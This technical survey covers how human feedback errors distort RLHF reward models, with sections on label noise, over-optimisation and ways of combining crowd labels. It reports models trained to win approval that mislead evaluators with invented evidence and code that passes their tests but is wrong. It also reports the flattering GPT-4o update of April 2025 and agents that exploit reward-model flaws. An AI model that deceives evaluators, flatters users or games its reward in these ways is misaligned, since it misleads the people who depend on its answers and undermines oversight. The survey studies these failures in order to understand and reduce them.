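Workers who can't check an answer have to judge it by features they can see, such as length. A longer answer appears to offer more support and takes more effort to check. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the score that workers think an answer deserves. An answer that is 300 words longer but 1 point worse then has a perceived lead of 0.5, and workers prefer it in 62% of comparisons. The reward model learns that lead as if it were a difference in quality, and the agent can usually add words more easily than improve its reasoning.

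*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research and finds that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or in line with their own views. In one of the studies it describes, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the model's answers became longer and worse.

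Workers' preference for answers that match their own views is hard to remove by averaging over a crowd. Users often tell a chatbot what they think, so it can agree with each of them in turn, and people with opposite opinions then reward the same behaviour. If an evenly divided crowd judged a fixed answer instead, its votes would tend to cancel. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence, from Sharma and colleagues. In a public dataset released by Anthropic, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes reduced truthfulness.

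### When approval and error rise together

Wen and colleagues measured how training a model changes people's ability to judge it. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could count people's mistakes as well as their approvals.

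For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork judged answers with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged output on 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. Workers earned more money for correct judgements.

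The reward during training came from three sources. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. For programming, a program was automatically rewarded if it passed its two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because the students mostly wrote a few simple tests. The correlation between the rule's results and people's judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's.

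| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of all judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the models' accuracy barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing on a question with two options. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the people in the two reading settings and for 90% of the programmers, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible participants.

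The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the reading task, both the trained and untrained models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable and its arguments had fewer contradictions. On the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. One such program passed all of one student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet people easily rejected it.

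Researchers dispute whether ordinary training would do this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens during training on the reading task. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, but their paper doesn't mention this.

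Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with full passages, a newer base model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They attribute the earlier model's tendency to earn more reward while becoming less accurate entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, which suggests that the new base model or prompt also made a difference.

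The critics did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, but most were intact. The original finding about people therefore still stands in a narrower form. When rewards are assigned without a way to check whether answers are true, training can produce wrong answers that people accept more often, even with the passage in front of them. It is unknown how often a properly built training run would do the same. Wen and colleagues' own control is consistent with the critique, since models trained on correctness became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less.

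*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a different setting. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, but it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims in a simulated marketplace. These results measure what evaluators liked and how the model wrote, so they don't show how often anyone was fooled.

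### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' approval has misled people in real products. The clearest public case is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

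OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other changes. It initially judged that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the votes probably made the flattery worse because users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also suspected that changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations contributed in some cases. It published no test that separates the effect of the votes from that of the other changes.

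The checks before release failed. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and got good results from their votes, their preferences between answers and how they used it. But users' approval was now part of both the training and the test, so a bias towards agreeable answers would raise the score on each. Other automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it.

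The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

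### Better views, more time, specialists and critiques

When workers can't see a mistake, the most direct remedy is to give them a better view. OpenAI dealt with the gripper by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) finds that automatic judges also depend on the view. Nearly every judge was less accurate when the decisive camera view was hidden, and judges with separate inputs for several cameras recovered what one view hid. When no camera showed the task, most of the judges that compared pairs of images still reported progress, because they had no way to answer that the evidence was insufficient.

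Designers can give workers a "can't tell" button, as Christiano's contractors had, but it helps only those who realise that something is missing. The people who watched the gripper didn't realise this, because they thought they had seen a grasp. Showing workers more can also hide the important part, as with the assistant that produces overly long logs. It is therefore better for designers to choose which evidence workers see than to let the agent choose it.

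Giving workers more time per item makes data collection much longer. Judging 5,500 items at three minutes each takes 275 hours, compared with about five hours for the quick comparisons of Atari clips. There is little evidence on whether the extra time reduces errors, because Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. Their students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs despite spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540), but such a small difference is weak evidence about what an hour would do. The task-specific reward model had learned from people who worked without a time limit, and it produced the highest error rate of the three settings. Those people's care was partly wasted because the reward model had no passage to check arguments against.

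Specialists can catch mistakes that other people miss, as when OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in users' votes. But specialists also share habits, and an agent can learn to produce work that passes their usual checks. The programming students in the study by Wen and colleagues knew Python, but most of them checked programs with a few simple inputs, as the training reward was designed to do. The study didn't compare people of different skill, so it can't show how much further expertise would have helped.

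The remaining proposal is to have an AI system write a critique that points out possible flaws for the worker to verify. In the earlier example, only three workers in ten would catch the false date in a chatbot's answer. If a critic flags 60% of such errors and 80% of workers confirm a flagged one, the average worker catches 60% of them (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), twice as many as before. But the majority will still miss most of the errors the critic didn't flag, however many workers vote. A critic that also reports flaws that don't exist will convince some workers that correct answers are wrong.

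Wen and colleagues note that researchers have tried critiques, automatic test cases, debates between models and splitting a task into smaller parts, but that few have tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. They trained a detector to read a model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned from feedback to mislead. A critic trained on workers' approval of its critiques can also learn to mislead, because training rewards it, like the chatbot, for sounding convincing.

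## What wrong answers do to the reward and the behaviour

Wrong answers change the scores that the reward model learns, and the agent then searches for the behaviour with the highest score. An error that looks minor in the scores can make the behaviour much worse, which is one reason why experiments on noisy feedback seem to contradict one another.

### Random reversals shrink the scores

Suppose that workers choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, and that slips of the finger then reverse each recorded choice with probability ε. (Here ε counts only these extra reversals, on top of the disagreement that the formula already allows for.) Write ΔR for A's score minus B's. A vote for A enters the record if the worker chose A and didn't slip, or chose B and did:

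recorded preference for A = (1 − ε)σ(ΔR) + ε(1 − σ(ΔR)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(ΔR).

Suppose 90% of choices truly favour A, and each answer has a probability ε = 0.2 of being wrong. A then receives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of the recorded votes. A reward model fitted to those votes gives A a lead of ln(74/26), about 1.05, when the true gap is ln 9, about 2.2.

| True score gap | True preference for A | Fitted gap, ε = 0.2 | Fitted gap, ε = 0.3 |
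|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.39 | 0.85 |

Reversed votes shrink small gaps in reward to about 1 − 2ε of their true size, where ε is the fraction of votes reversed. Large gaps shrink much more, because with 20% of votes reversed, the votes on any pair of answers can split no more unevenly than 80 to 20. A disastrous answer is therefore penalised only slightly more than a clearly worse one.

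Shrunken scores keep the agent closer to the original model. When training penalizes moving away from that model with weight κ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/κ), where r is the answer's score. If the original model wrote A and B equally often and κ is 1, training on the true gap of 2.2 gives about nine As for every B, while training on the fitted gap gives fewer than three. Designers can compensate by lowering κ, which restores the gaps between close answers but not the lost distinction between bad and disastrous ones.

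### When the ranking survives

As long as ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive and the better answer still gets most of the recorded votes, so enough votes will put any single pair in the right order. Above one half, the order reverses. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the programmed reward in 55% of pairs in one dataset and 60% in another, both about a simulated robot hand. Pure guessing would give about 50%, so if the samples are large enough, the labellers were probably judging by something other than the programmed reward. The paper treats the contradictions as noise.

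The overall ranking of behaviours is less secure, but it stays the same if workers compare every pair equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks behaviours by the share of votes each one wins, and reversed answers turn a share w into ε + (1 − 2ε)w, which keeps the shares in the same order.

That guarantee no longer holds when workers compare some pairs of answers more often than others. Suppose that four answers have true scores of 4 (A), 3 (B), 1.5 (C) and 0 (D), and that workers compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. At ε = 0.2, A's lead over D shrinks from 4 to 1.32. B's lead over D is the sum of two gaps of 1.5, B over C and C over D. Each gap shrinks to 0.80, for a total of 1.61, so the reward model ranks B above A. More votes on the same three pairs will never correct this error, but comparing A with B directly would.

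Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a reward that keeps the true ranking is enough to improve on the starting policy. This doesn't guarantee finding the best policy, which also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

### The cost in labels

Reversals also mean that workers have to supply more votes. If the true preference for A is ½ + d, the recorded preference is ½ + (1 − 2ε)d. For a nearly even pair, chance moves the average of n votes by about 1/(2√n), so the number of votes needed to detect the lead grows as

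1/(1 − 2ε)².

This is about 2.8 times as many votes at ε = 0.2, 6.3 times at 0.3, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. For a pair on which true preferences split 60 to 40, a majority vote needs about 65 votes to be right 95% of the time without reversals, 185 at ε = 0.2 and 420 at ε = 0.3. Clearer pairs need far fewer. If everyone prefers the same answer, one vote is enough without reversals, and about 15 are enough at ε = 0.3.

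By the same formula, 100,000 existing labels on close pairs are worth about 36,000 clean ones at ε = 0.2, but only 4,000 at 0.4 and 1,000 at 0.45. If a project has more labels than it needs, its results may barely change as the reversal rate rises from 0 to 20%, then get much worse between 20% and 40%.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) derive a similar rule for language models. In their analysis, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic terms, where γ measures how tightly the model's internal representations of each kind of example cluster. Noise therefore requires the most extra labels when the model can barely tell the two kinds apart to begin with.

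### Errors that depend on the behaviour

More votes help against random reversals because those reversals favour no particular behaviour. Suppose instead that workers judge every pair correctly except those where one answer contains an invented quotation, and that 60% of votes on those pairs are reversed. If such pairs make up 5% of the data, the overall flip rate is only 3%. But on those pairs, a true preference of 95% for the honest answer becomes 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 41%, so the answer with the invented quotation gets most of the votes. The reward model learns to add points for invented quotations, and more data of the same kind only makes its estimate of that bonus more precise. These reversals change which behaviour scores highest, even though random reversals of 20% of votes, spread over evenly compared answers, would not.

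Pan and colleagues show how ordinary training absorbs such errors. If ε(x) is the chance of a wrong label on item x, the expected loss on that item is

(1 − ε(x)) × (loss against the true label) + ε(x) × (loss against the wrong label).

Training reduces the whole sum, so where ε(x) is high, the wrong label determines most of the adjustment. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to errors caused by raters' condition while they work. It predicts that the reward model will probably learn these errors and that a larger dataset may not help, but it argues this from related research and does not test it.

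A systematic error does not always do this kind of harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shifted the training ratings along their scale. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without the shift. This is probably because moving all the ratings in the same way leaves most comparisons between answers unchanged. By contrast, the biases described in the previous section, such as a liking for length, favour some answers over others.

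### Why optimisation finds the mistakes

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide to the best behaviour. Suppose a chatbot writes N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest, a method called *best-of-N*. The answers' true scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds to each a random error with the same mean and standard deviation. With N = 100, the chosen answer has an average reward-model score of 3.5 but an average true score of 1.8. About half of its score is error, because picking the highest score favours answers with large positive errors.

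Errors of this kind slow improvement down but don't reverse it. A rare, large error can. Let one answer in 1,000 exploit a flaw, so that its true score is −3 and the reward model gives it 6:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that a flawed one is among them | Average reward-model score of the choice | Average true score of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
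| 1,000 | 63% | 5.5 | −1.1 |

In *over-optimisation*, the true score rises and then collapses while the reward-model score keeps rising. A dataset of 5,000 comparisons would contain the flawed answer only about ten times, so a check on ordinary pairs would barely detect the problem. Reinforcement learning makes the same search by adjusting the policy, and can raise the probability of an answer that the original model almost never wrote.

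The same pattern appears when people judge the output. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Human evaluators found it better after 79 steps and much worse after 158, although its reward-model score rose throughout.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described the usual curve in 2023. Let K be the average of ln(π/ρ), the quantity in the penalty from earlier, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. The true score first rises in proportion to √K and later falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend this result to the number of comparisons, M. They find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

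√min(ln M, K).

Moving the policy further therefore helps only until K reaches about ln M, because the data cannot support more improvement. Optimising beyond that point risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Collecting more data raises the limit slowly, since √ln M grows only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000.

In their experiment, a large reward model replaced the human judge, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The highest true score from best-of-N followed the predicted curve closely, though slightly less so when Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain ln M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The team has not tested the rule on human choices or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

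### Atari agents and the online loop

The classic experiments on label noise and over-optimisation are in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Agents playing nine games learned first from recordings of expert play, then from up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. A simulated worker that followed the game's score made most of the comparisons, but contractors made them in some runs.

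The contractors' mistake rates were between 5% and 10%. When the researchers gave the simulated worker mistake rates like these, performance fell little in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in that game are rare, so most pairs of clips contain none and comparing them provides no information. That probably leaves too few useful labels to offset a wrong one.

Contractors also did clearly worse than the simulated worker in Pong and Breakout, for a different reason. They cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. These errors depend on the behaviour being judged, so more answers from the same people would have reinforced them.

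The team then took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found ways to raise the predicted reward while the game score fell. The labels came from the simulated worker, so a reward model can have exploitable flaws even when none of the answers are wrong.

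Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. In online training, once the agent exploits a loophole often enough, clips of it appear in the next comparisons, workers vote against them and the reward model changes. In some runs, the game score still fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. This may be because, by the cost formula, workers need about six times as many votes to correct a small error at ε = 0.3, and the agent keeps exploiting the error in the meantime.

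Three things can stop this correction from working:

- Workers may make the same mistake again. If they are fooled by the behaviour in most comparisons, each round of training produces more of it and each new set of votes approves it again.
- The evidence can run out. If a share f of answers has the flaw, 2f(1 − f) of randomly drawn pairs set a flawed answer against a sound one. That is half of the pairs when f is 50%, but only 2% when f is 99%.
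- A good behaviour can get too low a score. The agent then stops producing it, so workers never get the chance to correct the mistake. Overrated behaviours get tested much more often than underrated ones.

Some systems generate their own rewards, with no outside correction. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), language models learned arithmetic from rewards based on their own answers, without human labels. Rewarding a model's most common answer produces no errors when that answer is right. When it is wrong, stronger agreement among the model's answers makes the reward less accurate, and the errors build up during training.

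### Noise added to language-model data

Researchers can measure the effect of noise directly by reversing a known share of the labels in a dataset. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries and dialogue, reversing between 5% and 50% of the labels. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model to make the recorded choices more probable, without a separate reward model. They used a larger reward model to supply the true labels and, after training, to measure how often the trained model's outputs beat the original's.

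Below a flip rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in the flip rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45%, and training made it worse only at 50%. The cost formula predicts this pattern. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model did not help and sometimes made results worse.

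The choice of dataset matters as much as the amount of noise. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained reward models on three public datasets and tested all of them on RewardBench:

| Training data | No added reversals | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

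Skywork-Reward is a carefully curated dataset, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers added noise. HH-RLHF lost only two points, but it also started lower. The team cites an earlier estimate, by Wang and colleagues, that 20% to 30% of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong. Datasets can therefore have very different error rates before any noise is added. An automated check by Pan and colleagues flagged 1.4% of the labels in one public dataset and 48% in another, although a flagged label is not necessarily wrong. Skywork-Reward and HH-RLHF also differ in content, so existing noise is unlikely to fully explain why added noise affected them differently.

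The effect of wrong labels also depends on how easily a model can separate positive from negative examples. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, one about willingness to make a certain kind of trade and the other about a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's internal representations of positive and negative examples were more than three times as far apart in the first set. Accuracy on that set held up to a higher rate of flipped labels, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly. A smaller model separated the examples less well and tolerated less noise, so the amount of noise a dataset can tolerate can depend on the model.

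Results also depend on what the researchers measure. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 0% and 50% of HH-RLHF's labels and trained two reward models of different sizes. At 10%, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the better answer fell by 0.9 points, too little for most quality checks to detect. The average gap between its scores for the two answers shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16.3% (32.6% for the larger model). The derivation above predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and a little under 20% for a 90% preference, so one measured value is below the predicted range and the other is above it.

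Wu then used the reward models with the smaller gaps to choose among up to 64 answers, and judged the chosen answers with the reward model trained on the unaltered data. The benefit of choosing fell as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. Every reward model's own scores still rose with the number of answers, even when the model had been trained on random labels. That model's scores had come to track answer length, so a team watching only the reward would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

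The training method may also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that reversing 20% of labels lowered DPO's win rate only from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness. But they also report that when a separate reward model is trained on noisy labels, the policy trained on it is substantially worse. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports that 25% label noise made over-optimisation more severe for most reward models, under both best-of-N and PPO. Combining several reward models, for example by averaging them, reduces the problem, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this still works with 35% noise.

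The damage from wrong labels on close pairs depends on whether some or all of them are reversed, which explains an apparent contradiction between two studies. Aouad and colleagues found that their rule held when Bradley–Terry noise changed a third of the labels, mostly on close pairs. When Wu reversed the closest 30% of pairs, the reward signal almost disappeared, while reversing the clearest 30% left most of it intact. Bradley–Terry noise reverses at most about half the labels on close pairs, so those labels are still right more often than wrong. Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs, which taught the reward model to prefer the worse option in each.

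## Combining several workers' answers to the same question

When only one worker judges each pair, any mistake goes straight into the training data. If several workers judge the same pair, designers can combine their answers into a single label before training. Majority vote, the simplest method, counts every worker's answer equally. Other methods use the answers to estimate which workers are usually right, then give those workers more weight. These weighted methods work best when workers make independent errors and each question has a right answer.

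### Majority vote

Suppose that an odd number of workers, n, judge a pair, and that each is right with probability p regardless of what the others do. The majority is then right with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

| Each worker's accuracy | 3 votes | 5 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
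| 60% | 65% | 68% | 79% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 21% |

The last row describes a comparison that misleads most people, so extra votes make the wrong label more likely.

Most datasets probably contain both ordinary pairs, which workers usually judge correctly, and misleading pairs, which they usually get wrong. If four-fifths of the pairs are ordinary and workers are 70% accurate on those and 40% accurate on the misleading ones, a single answer is right 64% of the time, a majority of three 70% and a majority of fifteen 80%. With more votes, accuracy peaks at about 82% and then falls back towards 80%, as the majority becomes right on nearly every ordinary pair and wrong on nearly every misleading one.

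Majority vote also assumes that workers are equally reliable, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. Suppose that one worker is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The first says A and the other two say B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the two explanations compare as follows:

- If A is right, the first worker was right and the others were both wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If B is right, the first worker was wrong and the others were both right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

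A is four times as likely as B, so its probability is 0.8, yet the majority picks B. Over 1,000 comparisons, these three workers would split like this:

| How the workers split | Comparisons | Majority right | 90% worker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 340 | 324 | 324 |
| The 90% worker is outvoted | 180 | 36 | 144 |
| One of the 60% workers is outvoted | 480 | 432 | 432 |
| Total | 1,000 | 792 | 900 |

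In this case, a majority vote would give designers worse labels than the best worker alone, and they would pay for three times as many answers.

The best rule for workers with independent errors gives each vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the worker's accuracy, and picks the side with the larger total. A 90% accurate worker's vote has a weight of 2.20 and a 60% accurate worker's has 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker workers to outvote the stronger one. A worker who clicks at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. The rule is hard to apply because designers rarely know how accurate each worker is.

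### Estimating workers and labels together

Dawid and Skene published a model that addresses this problem in 1979, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as one of the most influential in crowdsourcing. It gives each worker a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely the worker is to give each answer for each true label. This holds more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a worker answers A 90% of the time when A is better, and 40% of the time when B is better. Because this worker leans towards A, their vote for A is weaker evidence (a ratio of 0.9 to 0.4) than their vote for B (0.6 to 0.1).

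The estimate takes four steps:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each worker gave each answer when the label was A and when it was B. These shares fill in the confusion matrices. Record how common each label is as well.
3. Revise the labels. For each comparison, multiply the overall frequency of label A by the probability, from each worker's matrix, of the answer that worker gave. Do the same for B, and rescale the two results so that they add up to 1.
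4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle. A comparison that is now 80% likely to be A counts as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B.

This is a form of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a general method for estimating unobserved quantities. No round makes the recorded answers less probable under the model.

If the three workers above have judged a very large number of comparisons, and each errs equally often in both directions, comparing their answers with the majority vote gives initial accuracy estimates of 82% for the best worker and 76% for each of the others. The first revision puts the best worker's chance of being right when outvoted at only 31%. This estimate rises to 51% by the sixth revision and moves towards the correct figure of 80% with further revisions.

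The method can find the best worker without any known answers because it uses the rates at which workers agree. Two workers with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The best worker agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16 for the first two pairs and 0.04 for the third. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64 for the best worker, so p is 0.9. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% fit these agreement rates equally well, so designers also have to assume that most workers do better than chance. The calculation needs at least three workers who have judged many of the same comparisons.

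It also needs the workers' errors to be independent. Suppose the two weaker workers are still right 60% of the time but always give the same answer, because both choose the longer text. The same equations would then estimate their accuracy at 100% and the best worker's at 58%. Majority vote would produce the same labels, but it wouldn't give false evidence that the two workers can be trusted.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a remedy that sorts workers into groups whose answers are correlated, estimates one answer for each group, and then combines those estimates. In a simulation with 80 workers in four groups, this gave more accurate labels than ignoring the groups. It cannot help if nearly all the workers prefer longer responses, because there is then no second group to disagree.

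Estimating workers' reliability does reduce errors on questions with known answers. Ibrahim and colleagues report results for three sets of two-choice questions that workers on Mechanical Turk had answered:

| Dataset | Items | Workers | Majority vote, wrong labels | Dawid–Skene, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

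None of these datasets records preferences between an agent's behaviours, which are harder to combine because there may be no true label. The estimate can also settle on a poor solution if the first guess is bad, and the matrix for a worker who has given only a few answers is unreliable. The basic model assumes that a worker is equally accurate on easy and hard items. Extended versions allow for difficulty, but they have to estimate more quantities from the same answers.

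### The spectral method in Crowd-PrefRL

For Crowd-PrefRL, Chhan and colleagues use the same information about agreement but replace the repeated rounds with a single calculation. They record each answer as +1 for clip A or −1 for clip B, and compute the covariance of every pair of workers' answers. If A and B are right equally often and errors are independent, the covariance of two workers' answers is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), the same product as before. The *leading eigenvector* of the table of covariances is, apart from its scale, the list of numbers, one for each worker, whose products best reproduce the table. These numbers, v, become the workers' weights:

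label = the sign of Σ vᵢ fᵢ,

where fᵢ is worker i's answer.

For the three workers above, the ideal weights are proportional to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the best worker outvotes the other two. In practice, the table also contains each worker's covariance with themselves, which is 1 however accurate they are. With only three workers, this distorts the weights to about 1, 0.77 and 0.77, and the two weaker workers together outvote the best one. The distortion shrinks as the crowd grows, so the method works better for large crowds than for small panels.

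Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 workers) judging clips of a walking robot. The simulated workers combined Bradley–Terry noise, slips and slight short-sightedness in different amounts. The spectral labels contained fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds. The difference was mostly under four percentage points and was largest when the workers varied most in accuracy. The combined labels were also more accurate than those of the best individual worker in nearly every crowd.

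The team then trained agents on three robot tasks, using labels from two crowds of 15 simulated workers. They chose one crowd because the spectral method was about four points more accurate than majority vote, and the other because the two methods were about equally accurate. With the first crowd, agents trained on the spectral labels earned more reward than those trained on majority-vote labels in all three tasks, and in two tasks they came close to agents trained on perfect labels. With the second crowd, the difference was smaller. Chhan and colleagues suggest that a few points of label accuracy may matter this much because better labels improve every round of reward learning. But the evidence comes from one hand-picked crowd in each condition, and the reported averages leave out the best two and worst two of ten runs. The workers' errors were also mostly independent, as the method assumes.

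The method currently requires every worker to answer every question. A robot task that needs 700 comparisons would take 10,500 answers from a crowd of 15, which is practical for short clips but not for long chatbot answers. An older eigenvector method with the same requirement did worse than majority vote on all three Mechanical Turk datasets in the review by Ibrahim and colleagues. On RTE it got 49.1% of labels wrong, about as many as guessing would. Missing answers may be part of the reason.

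### Finding a group with another goal

The weights can also show that some workers are judging by a different standard. In another experiment, Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 workers watching a one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. They trained the agent separately, on the average of the two goals. After 25,000 training steps, the two groups' weights were on opposite sides of roughly zero.

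After 100,000 steps the split had disappeared, because the agent had learned to do both things well. The clips with more speed now usually had more height too, so the two groups chose the same ones even though their goals had not changed. Whether designers can detect a minority therefore depends on which clips they show.

In a larger crowd, split into groups of 110 and 40 workers, a standard clustering program found the two groups from the weights alone at 25,000 steps. The researchers then combined the answers within each group, which produced labels that were about 1% wrong for the minority and all correct for the majority. Designers could train a reward model for each group on such labels, but the researchers did not do so and leave open how to balance the groups' wishes.

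The same weights can do harm if designers do not look for a split among the workers. When a minority worker with a negative weight votes for the clip with the higher jump, that vote adds to the other clip's total. The spectral method treats this worker the same as someone who misread which button meant "better".

### Reliability estimates in language-model training

Huang and colleagues apply the Dawid–Skene estimate to language models in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Workers can prefer A, prefer B or call a tie, so each has a three-by-three confusion matrix. A worker's reliability, q, is the average of their probabilities of answering correctly for each of the three possible true labels. RGPO assigns each comparison its most probable label, drops those labelled as ties, and trains on the rest with DPO or a similar algorithm.

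It then weights each remaining comparison by how far the workers agree. Let P be the share of the total reliability, among workers who did not call a tie, that belongs to those who chose A. The program calculates

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) and weight = ½(tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1),

and multiplies the comparison's loss by the weight. H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the two sides are equal.

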